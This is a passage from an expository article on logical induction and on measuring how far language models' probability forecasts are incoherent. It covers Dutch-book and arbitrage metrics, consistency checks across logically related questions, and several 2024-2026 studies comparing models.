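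- The price of each sentence settles down. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The final prices are coherent. They fit a probability distribution over the worlds that never close.
- The reasoner recognizes patterns before the proofs arrive. If a program can efficiently write out a series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, however long its proof.
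- Prices respect logical relations between sentences that are still undecided. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of its three possible outputs on the *n*th input add up to nearly 1 by day *n*, once *n* is large.
- If no efficient trader can predict which sentences in a series are true, the prices approach the share that are true. For "this digit of π is a 7", at places too remote to compute, the price approaches 0.1 if the digits really are that unpredictable.
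- The reasoner's price for a sentence about its own prices is sensible. For "Today's price for this sentence is below 0.80", the price approaches 0.80, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.80 it is on.
- The reasoner trusts its later judgment, in that today's price approaches the price it expects to post in the future.

A trader has time to test a number for factors, so primality is not unpredictable in this sense. As *n* grows, a logical inductor's price on day *n* for "*n* is prime" gets close to 1 if *n* is prime and 0 if it isn't. The forecaster's 0.4 was reasonable only for someone who could only divide by 2, 3 and 5. The standard depends on how much calculation the traders can do, and the same construction works with slower or faster traders.

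Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee calibration only where the share of true sentences converges. Otherwise, they can guarantee only that the share returns close to what the prices imply again and again. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But each block, once complete, contains about 90 percent of the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences swings between extremes and never settles near one half. The forecaster whose questions all depended on one election had the same problem.

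### Whether the criterion asks too much

The criterion rules out two kinds of trading profit. One is an unlimited gain in all open worlds, like the double-negation trader's. The other is an unlimited gain in some open world at limited risk. Coherence alone doesn't rule out the second, so a coherent forecaster can be certain that an obscure candidate will win.

A logical inductor cannot be this dogmatic about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. If the price sank toward 0, a trader could buy one ticket when it fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend at most 1 in total on an unlimited number of tickets, and there would always be an open world in which the sentence was true and every ticket paid.

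Oddly, this second prohibition means that a trader can exploit a reasoner that starts with the final prices a logical inductor approaches but never reaches, and posts them unchanged every day.

Suppose the language also describes an endless series of coin tosses whose results the axioms don't determine. The first ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, and coherent prices for them add up to 1, so at least one result costs no more than 1/1,024. The trader works through the possible results for one toss, then two, then three and so on. Each day it spends 1 on tickets for the next result on its list, each of which pays 1 if that result occurs, and it sells them the following day. Since the prices never change, it always gets its 1 back. When it reaches the cheap result, it holds at least 1,024 tickets, so in a world where the tosses come out that way it is at least 1,023 ahead. Longer sequences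 give larger gains, without limit, while the trader never risks more than 1. If the prices were still moving, it could lose money on its resales.

A reasoner that has reached its final prices would therefore fail a test that a reasoner still approaching those prices passes. Some researchers took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong and suggested two ways to weaken it. The first would count an unlimited gain only if the worlds in which it occurs have a positive total probability. The second would count it only if the trader's worth in some world grows toward infinity and stays high. The coin-toss trader would not meet this second condition, because its worth only spikes and is down by 1 on most days.

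Neither change is enough by itself. The final prices leave some probability that the tosses follow no computable pattern, and among those worlds are ones with positive total probability in which the price of the results so far shrinks toward 0. The coin-toss trader's spikes are unlimited in all of them, so the first change doesn't stop it. A different trader defeats the second change. It spends 1/2 on the cheaper result of the first toss, 1/4 on the cheaper way of continuing that result to two tosses, 1/8 on the cheaper way of continuing to three, and so on. Each continuation costs at most half as much as the one before, so every purchase buys at least one ticket. In the world where all these results occur, the trader's worth grows forever. (Making these choices continuous takes some care.)

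The two changes do work when made together. At the final prices, every ticket costs its probability, so a trader's average worth across the worlds is always zero. Its worth therefore cannot grow toward infinity in worlds with a positive total probability while staying above a fixed floor in the others, because the average would then grow too.

Abram Demski, who has worked on the theory, finds the result puzzling but does not think it damages the criterion. In unpublished work with Sam Eisenstat, he studied a weaker criterion that the final prices do meet. As he recalls their theorem, any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for *every* deductive process also meets the original one. The choice between the two would then matter only for prices designed for one particular process, which requires knowing in advance what that process will prove. The final prices are an example. They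 equal 1 for exactly the sentences that the axioms prove, so no program can compute them, and an actual reasoner loses nothing if the criterion excludes them.

### Guarantees without a date

A more practical complaint is that the criterion allows any finite number of blunders. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first million days, it would still meet the criterion, because traders can win only a finite amount in that time.

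We also can't compute in general when the prices will become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that falls outside a margin after the day computed for it. If the sentence is a theorem, we will eventually find a proof. If not, its price settles below 1, so we will eventually find such a price. This test would always give the right answer, but no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of a theory that can describe computer programs, so the program that computes the days cannot exist.

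The construction only loosely limits how much each trader can win. The *k*th trader with budget *b* must win less than 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*), because otherwise the combined trader would gain at least 1. For the 20th trader with a budget of 5, the limit is about 100 million. The order of the list matters a lot, but the criterion does not require useful traders to come early. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after the billionth, its prices for the first billion days would be the same, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

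Defenders answer that Bayesian learners have a similar weakness, because they are slow to accept a hypothesis that started with a tiny probability. Listing the traders from simple to complex might help, as it does in other learning methods, but the criterion gives no reason to prefer that order.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To test a single list of prices for 50 sentences, it may have to check 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, about a million billion, and it may have to test a huge number of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Users also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on one conjecture. In a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.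 They value it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Sentences that no proof will settle

A logical inductor gives an undecidable sentence a final price strictly between 0 and 1, and the prices of the sentence and its negation add up to 1. It is less clear whether that price means anything.

Peano arithmetic is consistent if no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. If it is consistent, its axioms cannot prove that it is. A logical inductor learns to assign a high probability that any particular computation searching for a contradiction will fail. But the probability it assigns to the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1, however many searches fail, because the axioms also allow worlds with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and a contradiction could correspond to one of those. One of the 17 desired properties was that a reasoner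 who sees more and more cases of a general law should become certain of it, but no computable reasoner can have that property and also be coherent in the limit.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider this a serious gap. They object that logical induction makes no special use of the words "every" and "some", so it doesn't relate a general claim to its cases as closely as probability theory would. It also takes a set of axioms for granted. They would like axioms to earn trust through the market, because traders who rely on them make money.

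In this alternative, a ticket is a position in a game. The holder of a ticket on "some number has property F" may choose any finite list of numbers and exchange the ticket for one on "one of these numbers has property F". The holder of a ticket on "every number has property F" must accept in exchange a ticket on "all of these numbers have property F", for a finite list that an opponent chooses. The exchanges continue until the ticket is on a sentence that anyone can check.

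The claim "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it looks true to a tester who checks only the numbers up to 1,000, because 1,000 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens at any other limit, so checking larger ranges never reveals that the claim is false. In the game, the opponent answers any finite list the holder chooses with a larger number, and the ticket pays 0. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no simpler design can work in general. Once sentences alternate "some" and "every" four times, no computable payout approaches 1 for all the true ones and 0 for all the false ones.

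The price of such a ticket is what traders would pay to play the game, which can differ from how likely they think the sentence is to be true. Someone who is certain that a number with property F exists, but has no idea how to find it, would pay very little. This fits the constructivist view in the philosophy of mathematics, which holds that a claim that something exists requires a way of finding it. People who reject that view may not accept the price as a probability.

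### Bets about the reasoner's own acts

When a reasoner uses its prices to make decisions, its choices affect which of its bets can be settled. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take either 5 dollars or 10 and uses a logical inductor to estimate what each choice would earn. A wealthy trader bets that the agent would end up with less if it took the 10, on the condition that the agent takes it. The agent therefore takes the 5, so the bet is called off and the trader gets its money back and can repeat the bet next time. The absurd estimate can last forever without anyone exploiting the reasoner.

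In this simple case, the agent could prove from its own instructions what each choice yields, and a logical inductor that gave full weight to proofs would avoid the mistake. The problem remains for decisions too complicated to settle by proof in the time available.

One remedy is to make the agent choose at random on a small share of occasions, so that some bets on each act get settled. This is dangerous if one of the acts could be disastrous. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson, because a random act can have different results from a deliberate one. Suppose the agent also receives 100 dollars whenever a predictor with the same information expects it to take the 5. While the agent usually takes the 5, it earns 105. On the rare occasions when it takes the 10 at random, the predictor still expects the 5, and the agent earns 110. The agent concludes that the 10 is better and starts taking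 it regularly. The predictor then comes to expect the 10, and the agent earns only 10.

Another problem arises when the agent knows something that the predictor doesn't. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss before it chooses. If the coin lands heads, it receives an extra $100, provided the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 on tails. The best plan is to take the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads, which earns $57.50 on average. But an agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by taking the $5, so it takes the $10, and its average falls to $10. Poker players face a similar choice when they play a weak hand in a way that conceals what they would do with a strong one.

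A Bayesian agent can avoid this loss by going back to the probabilities it had before the toss and following the plan that looked best then. If the hidden fact is mathematical, the agent would have to go back to prices it posted before doing the calculation. Nobody yet knows how to do this with a logical inductor, which has no fixed prior.

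## Testing language models with logically related questions

A language model's answers to forecasting questions are not guaranteed to be consistent with each other. A tester can look for conflicts without listing every possible world. The tester writes several logically related questions and asks the model each one in a separate session, so that it cannot adjust one answer to match another. Suppose the model gives Argentina a 0.5 chance of winning a World Cup but only a 0.4 chance of getting past the group stage. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, because no team can win the tournament without getting past the group stage.

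### Grading systems that outperform their graders

People can tell that a chess engine plays better than they do because it beats them, but they usually can't tell whether its evaluation of a particular position is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checking whether the engine's evaluations are consistent with each other. A person who doesn't know the right evaluation of either of two positions may still know that the two should be equal. If the engine evaluates them differently, it is wrong about at least one.

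One test used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine whose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. Yet in 20 percent of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of the equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09 percent they differed by more than 0.5. Leela's evaluation should also stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning before its recommended move and 0 percent afterward, because the move was a blunder.

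Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved positions to provoke disagreement found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random cases is therefore weak evidence about cases chosen to cause failures.

The same approach works for legal decisions, where people may disagree about the right answer. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one.

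For forecasting, they wrote 380 sets of questions and scored each conflict from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of sets that scored above 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
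| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation accounted for less than 20 percent of the large conflicts the researchers had found between rewordings of a question. They measured this variation by asking the same question four times in the same words.

The last row, which tests Bayes' rule, looks much worse than the others partly because it is scored on a different scale. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 gives a score of 0.2. For negation, the sum must differ from 1 by 0.2 to give the same score. The figures show that GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on each rule, but they can't be used to tell which rule GPT-4 was least consistent on.

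### Ten relations between forecasts

Paleka and colleagues expanded the method to ten consistency rules and measured every conflict in the same unit. F(P) is the model's forecast for the event P.

| Check | What the forecasts should satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), where Q is P in other words |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P implies Q |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
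| And | F(P and Q) is no more than the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and no less than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 or 0 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is no less than the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and no more than F(P) + F(Q) or 1 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

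The starting questions came from three sources:

- **Forecasting sites.** The researchers collected more than 500 questions from Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and mid-August 2024, and 242 of them passed their filter.
- **News articles.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned articles from July and August 2024 into questions. Reported events have usually happened, so most of the answers would have been yes. To balance them, GPT-4o wrote variants about other companies or places, for example changing a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. This produced 2,621 questions, of which the researchers used 1,000.
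- **Invented questions.** GPT-4o also wrote the 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. One asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

GPT-4o removed questions with unclear criteria. Before combining two questions, it rated how much sense the combination made, to avoid asking forecasters to estimate things like SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. After writing each set of related questions, it checked in a separate call that they had the intended logical relation.

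Every forecaster except o1-preview then answered 5,000 sets, 500 for each check. Of each 500, 200 were based on the forecasting sites and 300 on the news. o1-preview, an expensive OpenAI model, answered only 50 sets per check. The other models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and o1-mini, a cheaper relative of o1-preview. Both o1 models work through a problem at length before answering.

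### The profit a trader can guarantee

The definition of guaranteed profit given earlier caps the trader's total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead limit the trader by letting the price move as the trader buys. They use a logarithmic market maker, a dealer who quotes a price for each event and adjusts it after every trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *x* to *y* earns ln *y* − ln *x* if the event happens and ln(1 − *y*) − ln(1 − *x*) if it doesn't. The trader earns nothing on a conditional question whose condition isn't met.

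The dealer starts with the model's forecasts, and the trader moves them to new values. The **arbitrage metric** is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee in every possible world. Moving a forecast from *x* to *y* earns the trader the resulting change in the logarithmic score. The metric is therefore also the largest improvement in that score guaranteed by switching to another list of forecasts, which connects it to the accuracy argument as well as to Dutch books.

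For negation, let *a* be the forecast for P and *b* the forecast for "not P".

1. The trader's best final prices are coherent, because on any strictly proper and continuous score a coherent list beats every incoherent one in all worlds. Call them *p* and 1 − *p*.
2. If P happens, the trader earns ln *p* − ln *a* on the first question and ln *p* − ln(1 − *b*) on the second, for a total of 2 ln *p* − ln[*a*(1 − *b*)].
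3. If P doesn't happen, the total is 2 ln(1 − *p*) − ln[(1 − *a*)*b*].
4. Raising *p* increases the first total and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens when *p*/(1 − *p*) = √[*a*(1 − *b*)] / √[(1 − *a*)*b*].
5. Putting this value of *p* into either total gives

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√[*a*(1 − *b*)] + √[(1 − *a*)*b*]).

If the model gives 0.5 to P and 0.6 to "not P", the square roots are √0.2 and √0.3, which sum to 0.9949, and the profit is about 0.0102. The trader moves the two prices to about 0.449 and 0.551. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for failure on all ten checks. They describe it as the inconsistency of a forecaster who gives the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110 percent chance of winning a presidential election.

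The metric gives the same gap a higher score when the probabilities are extreme. Forecasts of 0.89 for P and 0.01 for "not P" also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, more than five times as large. The 0.01 forecast implies odds of 99 to 1 in favor of P, while the 0.89 forecast implies only about 8 to 1. With a capped stake, the guaranteed profit is 0.05 for both pairs of forecasts.

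### How much noise to forgive

Under de Finetti's theorem, any gap counts as incoherence, however small. But a good election model may give a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next because it uses random simulations, and that variation is no reason to reject it. Paleka and colleagues based a second measure, the **frequentist metric**, on this kind of forecaster. The forecaster simulates the world *n* times and reports how often each event happened. Its forecast for an event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is largest when *p* is 0.5.

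The metric compares the conflict between the forecasts with the amount of noise to expect. For negation it is

|*a* + *b* − 1| / √[*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001],

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. With 400 simulations, an honest forecaster of this kind would stay below about 0.129 in 99 percent of cases, so the researchers count anything above 0.129 as a failure. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass.

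The researchers chose 400 as the noise level so that the two metrics would give similar verdicts in simple cases. They did not measure it from any language model. A model whose answers vary more than this can fail even if its average answers are perfectly coherent.

### Failure rates in 2024 and since

The table gives the share of question sets on which the trader's guaranteed profit reached 0.01. GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering.

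| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

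The "consequence", "and" and "or" checks are easier to pass because they allow a range of answers, while the others require exact equality. The low failure rates for "consequence" and "and" are therefore not clear evidence that the models understand those relations better than negation.

Reasoning before answering did not always make models more consistent. On the news questions, Paleka and colleagues found an average guaranteed profit of 0.06 against o1-mini, compared with 0.03 against GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that answered without reasoning first. Across all the forecasters, though, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

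These results are for models from 2024. On the 2028 questions, the average profit against GPT-4o was 0.029. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives 0.031 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model released in 2025, and 0.026 for a version of it trained to forecast. Qwen3-8B was nearly as consistent as GPT-4o, but neither version of it was close to fully consistent.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model, GPT-5.1, a news search tool and asked it about events in mid-2026. For an event and its negation, the average squared error was 0.047, equivalent to the two probabilities adding up to a total that misses 1 by about 0.22. When exactly one of three or more events had to happen, the equivalent error was about 0.47. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the typical error may have been smaller. Some of the inconsistency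 may come from the searches, because the system searched separately for each question and could have based related forecasts on different articles.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that most models correctly identify when events exclude or imply one another. Both findings can be true, because a model that correctly identifies that only one candidate can win may still give the candidates probabilities that add up to 1.4 if the questions are asked separately.

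The best recent models do much better when the question itself contains the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as a machine inspection log. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of an event, of each possible hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. As in the expected-evidence check, the direct answer should equal the average of the conditional answers, weighted by the probabilities of the causes. The average gap between the two was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

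Potash also separated noise from lasting inconsistency by asking some questions in three wordings. If a model is coherent but unsteady, its gaps should change sign from one wording to another and average out. He measured gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. After he removed the noise from rewording, GLM's gap was 0.11, which could be chance, but Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's.

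All seven models were nearly consistent when the records included every probability and the event didn't depend on several linked claims, since the task was then a simple calculation. With linked claims, some inconsistency remained even when the records included every probability. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers, for example, were on average 0.22 higher than its weighted averages. Gaps were largest when the event required several linked claims to be true and the records described the evidence only in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Forecasts about the world are more like these cases than the simple calculations, because the model has to supply the numbers itself.

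### Errors that resemble people's

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that the models' errors followed a pattern psychologists had already found in people. If the errors were pure noise, forecasts for related events would be too high as often as too low. Zhu and Griffiths questioned GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero.

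If probabilities are coherent, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. Sums like this one, with as many positive terms as negative, averaged close to zero. P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should also equal zero, but it has one more positive term than negative, and sums of this kind came out too high. Sums with two extra positive terms were off by even more, and in people the error was about twice as large as with one extra term. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

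A theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler explains the pattern. It assumes that a person has coherent probabilities but can consult them only by drawing a few mental samples, and that the person tempers the result with a prior belief that pulls it toward one half. If the underlying probability is *θ*, the person draws *N* samples and the prior has strength *β*, the average answer is

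(*Nθ* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

With eight samples and a prior of strength 1, underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 in the A/B example would become answers of 0.34, 0.42 and 0.66. The two parts would then add up to 0.76, which is 0.1 more than the whole. The forecaster in that example made the opposite mistake and priced the whole above the sum of its parts. Each answer contains the same added constant of 0.1. These constants cancel when a sum has equally many positive and negative terms. Otherwise, the error grows with each extra positive term.

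Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training a model to predict the next word leads to a similar process. They acknowledge that their results fit a rival theory equally well, in which noise corrupts the samples and there is no prior. A respondent who answered 0.5 to everything would also produce an extreme form of the pattern.

Some of the ten checks cannot detect a pull toward one half, whatever its cause. If the pull moves a model's probabilities for an event and its negation from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.34 and 0.66, the answers still add up to 1 and pass the negation check. The and-or check cannot detect the pull either, while the "but" check can. The model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58 percent of the questions from forecasting sites. Since the pull does not cause such failures, they must come from noise or some other kind of inconsistency.

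### Faulty questions, thresholds and missing checks

A coherent forecaster can fail a consistency check if the questions don't have the logical relation that the tester intended. Paleka and colleagues gave GPT-4o an example of this problem in their instructions, pairing "Will at least half of the world's population live in Asia by 2050?" with "Will Asia have at least 3 billion residents by 2050?" A yes to the first implies a yes to the second only if the world's population stays above 6 billion. Everyday phrasing can also obscure the intended relation. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between the two, when the tester wants to know whether at least one will happen.

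Because GPT-4o both wrote and checked the sets, it may have missed some of its own mistakes. If one set in twenty were faulty, the faulty sets could account for most of GPT-4o's 7 percent failure rate on the consequence check, but only a small part of its 49 percent failure rate on negation. Faulty questions will matter more as models improve, because they will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

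The failure rates also depend on the threshold the researchers chose, a guaranteed profit of 0.01. Forecasts of 0.01 for an event and 0.95 for its negation fail because they allow a profit of 0.016, although they add up to 0.96, only 0.04 short of 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 pass, even though their total is off by 0.09. The metric also adds up the profits on all the questions in a set, so larger sets reach the threshold more easily. When Paleka and colleagues scaled the profit to the number of questions, GPT-4o's failure rate on expected evidence fell from 35 to 23 percent, while its rates on negation and paraphrase did not change.

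Average profits don't depend on the threshold for counting failures, but they can rank the checks differently than failure rates do. On the forecasting-site questions, o1-mini failed the "or" check less often than the and-or check, but its "or" failures were larger, so the average profit was higher on "or" (0.11 against 0.09).

A model can also improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its rate of large conflicts fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent on negation but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on rewordings.

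Each check tests only the constraints that hold for all events with a given logical form. The earlier prices of 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for "A or B" pass the "or" check, which allows any price from 0.4 to 0.7 for "A or B". But if only one candidate can win, a bettor can make a sure profit from these prices. They pass because the check doesn't use the fact that A and B exclude each other. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by searching for the best Dutch book across every combination of outcomes that could occur.

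## Searching for every guaranteed profit against a model

Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win a post, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.11. Any nine of these probabilities add up to 0.99, which would be coherent if the tenth were 0.01, so a tester who checks every group of nine finds nothing wrong. But all ten add up to 1.1. A ticket that pays 0.1 if a given candidate wins is worth 0.011 to the forecaster, so a bettor who sells the forecaster one ticket for each candidate collects 0.11, pays out 0.1 and keeps 0.01 whoever wins.

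Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives the general rule that if a bettor can combine tickets on at most *k* claims, the guaranteed profit measures only the worst inconsistency within any group of *k* claims. Raising *k* can increase this profit but never reduce it, and the bettor is sure to find every inconsistency only when *k* reaches the total number of claims. For a fixed *k*, a computer can do all the checks in polynomial time. Checking all the claims together is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every set of claims would also give fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

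The search is difficult because the number of possible worlds can double with each new event. A tester can avoid this by choosing a topic with only a few possible worlds and asking the model about every event that can be defined in terms of those worlds. There are then no other events to bet on, and a linear program finds the best Dutch book exactly. Andrews and Sarkar built their test of language models this way.

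### Fourteen questions about one stock

They divided a stock's return on the next trading day by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns and sorted the result into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. The result must fall in exactly one bin, so there are four possible worlds. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one, the bins form 14 events: four single bins, six pairs and four groups of three.

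The researchers sampled 100 stock-days by picking 50 dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They showed a model the stock's 60 past returns without naming the company, and asked for the probability of one event per session, to four decimal places. Fifteen models answered 365,100 queries, but 345,500 of these went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model used for the prompt experiments. OpenAI released that model before the first date in the sample, so it could not have seen the outcomes in training. Some of the other models may have seen them, but a model that remembered every outcome would be perfectly coherent.

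In one of the worse cases, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel in all four worlds, and the bettor keeps 0.0111.

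These three prices are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, rounded to four places. The model was given 60 past returns, so it probably counted how many fell in each range and used the share as its forecast. Since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49, at least one of the counts was wrong. A few errors like this would be enough to produce the average result. If a model miscounts a single event by one day and gets everything else right, a bettor can guarantee 0.0083 by trading that event against its negation.

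### Results for fifteen models

The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding to four decimal places could account for no more than 0.00005.

This was the best result of the fifteen. The average profit was higher against newer closed models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The worst result was 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model. Its forecasts were only a little more coherent than answering 0.5 to all 14 questions. A bettor could sell a model that did that a quarter of a ticket on each single bin, collect 0.5 and pay out 0.25, for a profit of 0.25.

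The ranking does not measure general ability. The researchers ran each model at its provider's default reasoning setting, and the amount of reasoning may matter a great deal. Andrews cites tests by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning broke far fewer of the standard axioms of rational choice. Also, if GPT-OSS-120B forecast by counting, it needed careful arithmetic more than knowledge of markets.

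The test separates models well with little data. Andrews and Sarkar compared all 105 pairs of models and found a clear difference in guaranteed profit for 101 of them. Unlike guaranteed profit, the Brier score is affected by luck, and the same forecasts gave a clear difference in Brier score for only 32 pairs. However, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

### What changes the profit

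To look for causes, the researchers changed one feature of the prompt at a time, always with GPT-OSS-120B and next-day returns.

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how many past returns fell in each bin | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns in each bin, then adjust by judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
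| Ask about an event and its negation together | Lower |
| Ask together about two events, neither of which implies the other | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Nearly zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal remark | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

Random variation explains little of the inconsistency, because 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five sessions. Averaging the answers never raises the guaranteed profit above the average for the separate sessions, but it cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. In this respect GPT-OSS-120B resembled Gemini 3.8 Flash in Potash's tests.

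Stating the counts probably helped because the model no longer had to produce them itself. Telling it to count and then use judgment made the result worse, perhaps because it then adjusted each event's probability separately. When it answered all 14 questions at once, it could settle on four probabilities and add them up, and the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. The model could therefore make these forecasts coherent, but it rarely did when it saw only one question. Asking everything together is not a general solution, because people usually ask a model about the event that concerns them without listing related ones.

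The experiment with irrelevant remarks used seven notes from the person requesting the forecast. At least six raised the profit by a statistically significant amount, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The profit rose most when the requester said they felt really optimistic about the stock, and when they admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent.

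The requester's gut feeling is a doubtful test of coherence. The same note accompanied every question, so the requester put an event at 70 percent in one session and its negation at 70 percent in another. A forecaster who gave the requester's opinion a little weight each time could be reasonable in every session and still set incoherent prices, because the sessions contained different information. This defense does not apply to the effect of the coffee, or of a note mentioning that the requester's phone battery was at 70 percent.

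For forecasts two, five and ten years ahead, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the profit on next-day forecasts. The longer horizon may not be the reason, since the profit was no higher at ten years than at two. The prompts for these questions were also more complicated, with instructions to assume that the stock would still be listed and to forecast the return on the target day alone instead of over the whole period.

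Andrews and Sarkar caution that forecasts of scaled stock returns may not be typical. They tried the different prompts on only one model, so they don't know whether a different prompt would change the ranking of the fifteen models.

### Questions that link two forecasts

A second set of experiments covered two stocks at once. For each of the 50 dates, GPT-OSS-120B received the past returns of both stocks and priced the 14 events for each stock. It also priced 16 joint events, one for each pairing of a bin for the first stock with a bin for the second.

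Without the joint events, any coherent prices for one stock are compatible with any coherent prices for the other, because the two returns could be independent. A bettor therefore gains nothing by combining the 28 events, and does best by staking everything against the less coherent set of prices.

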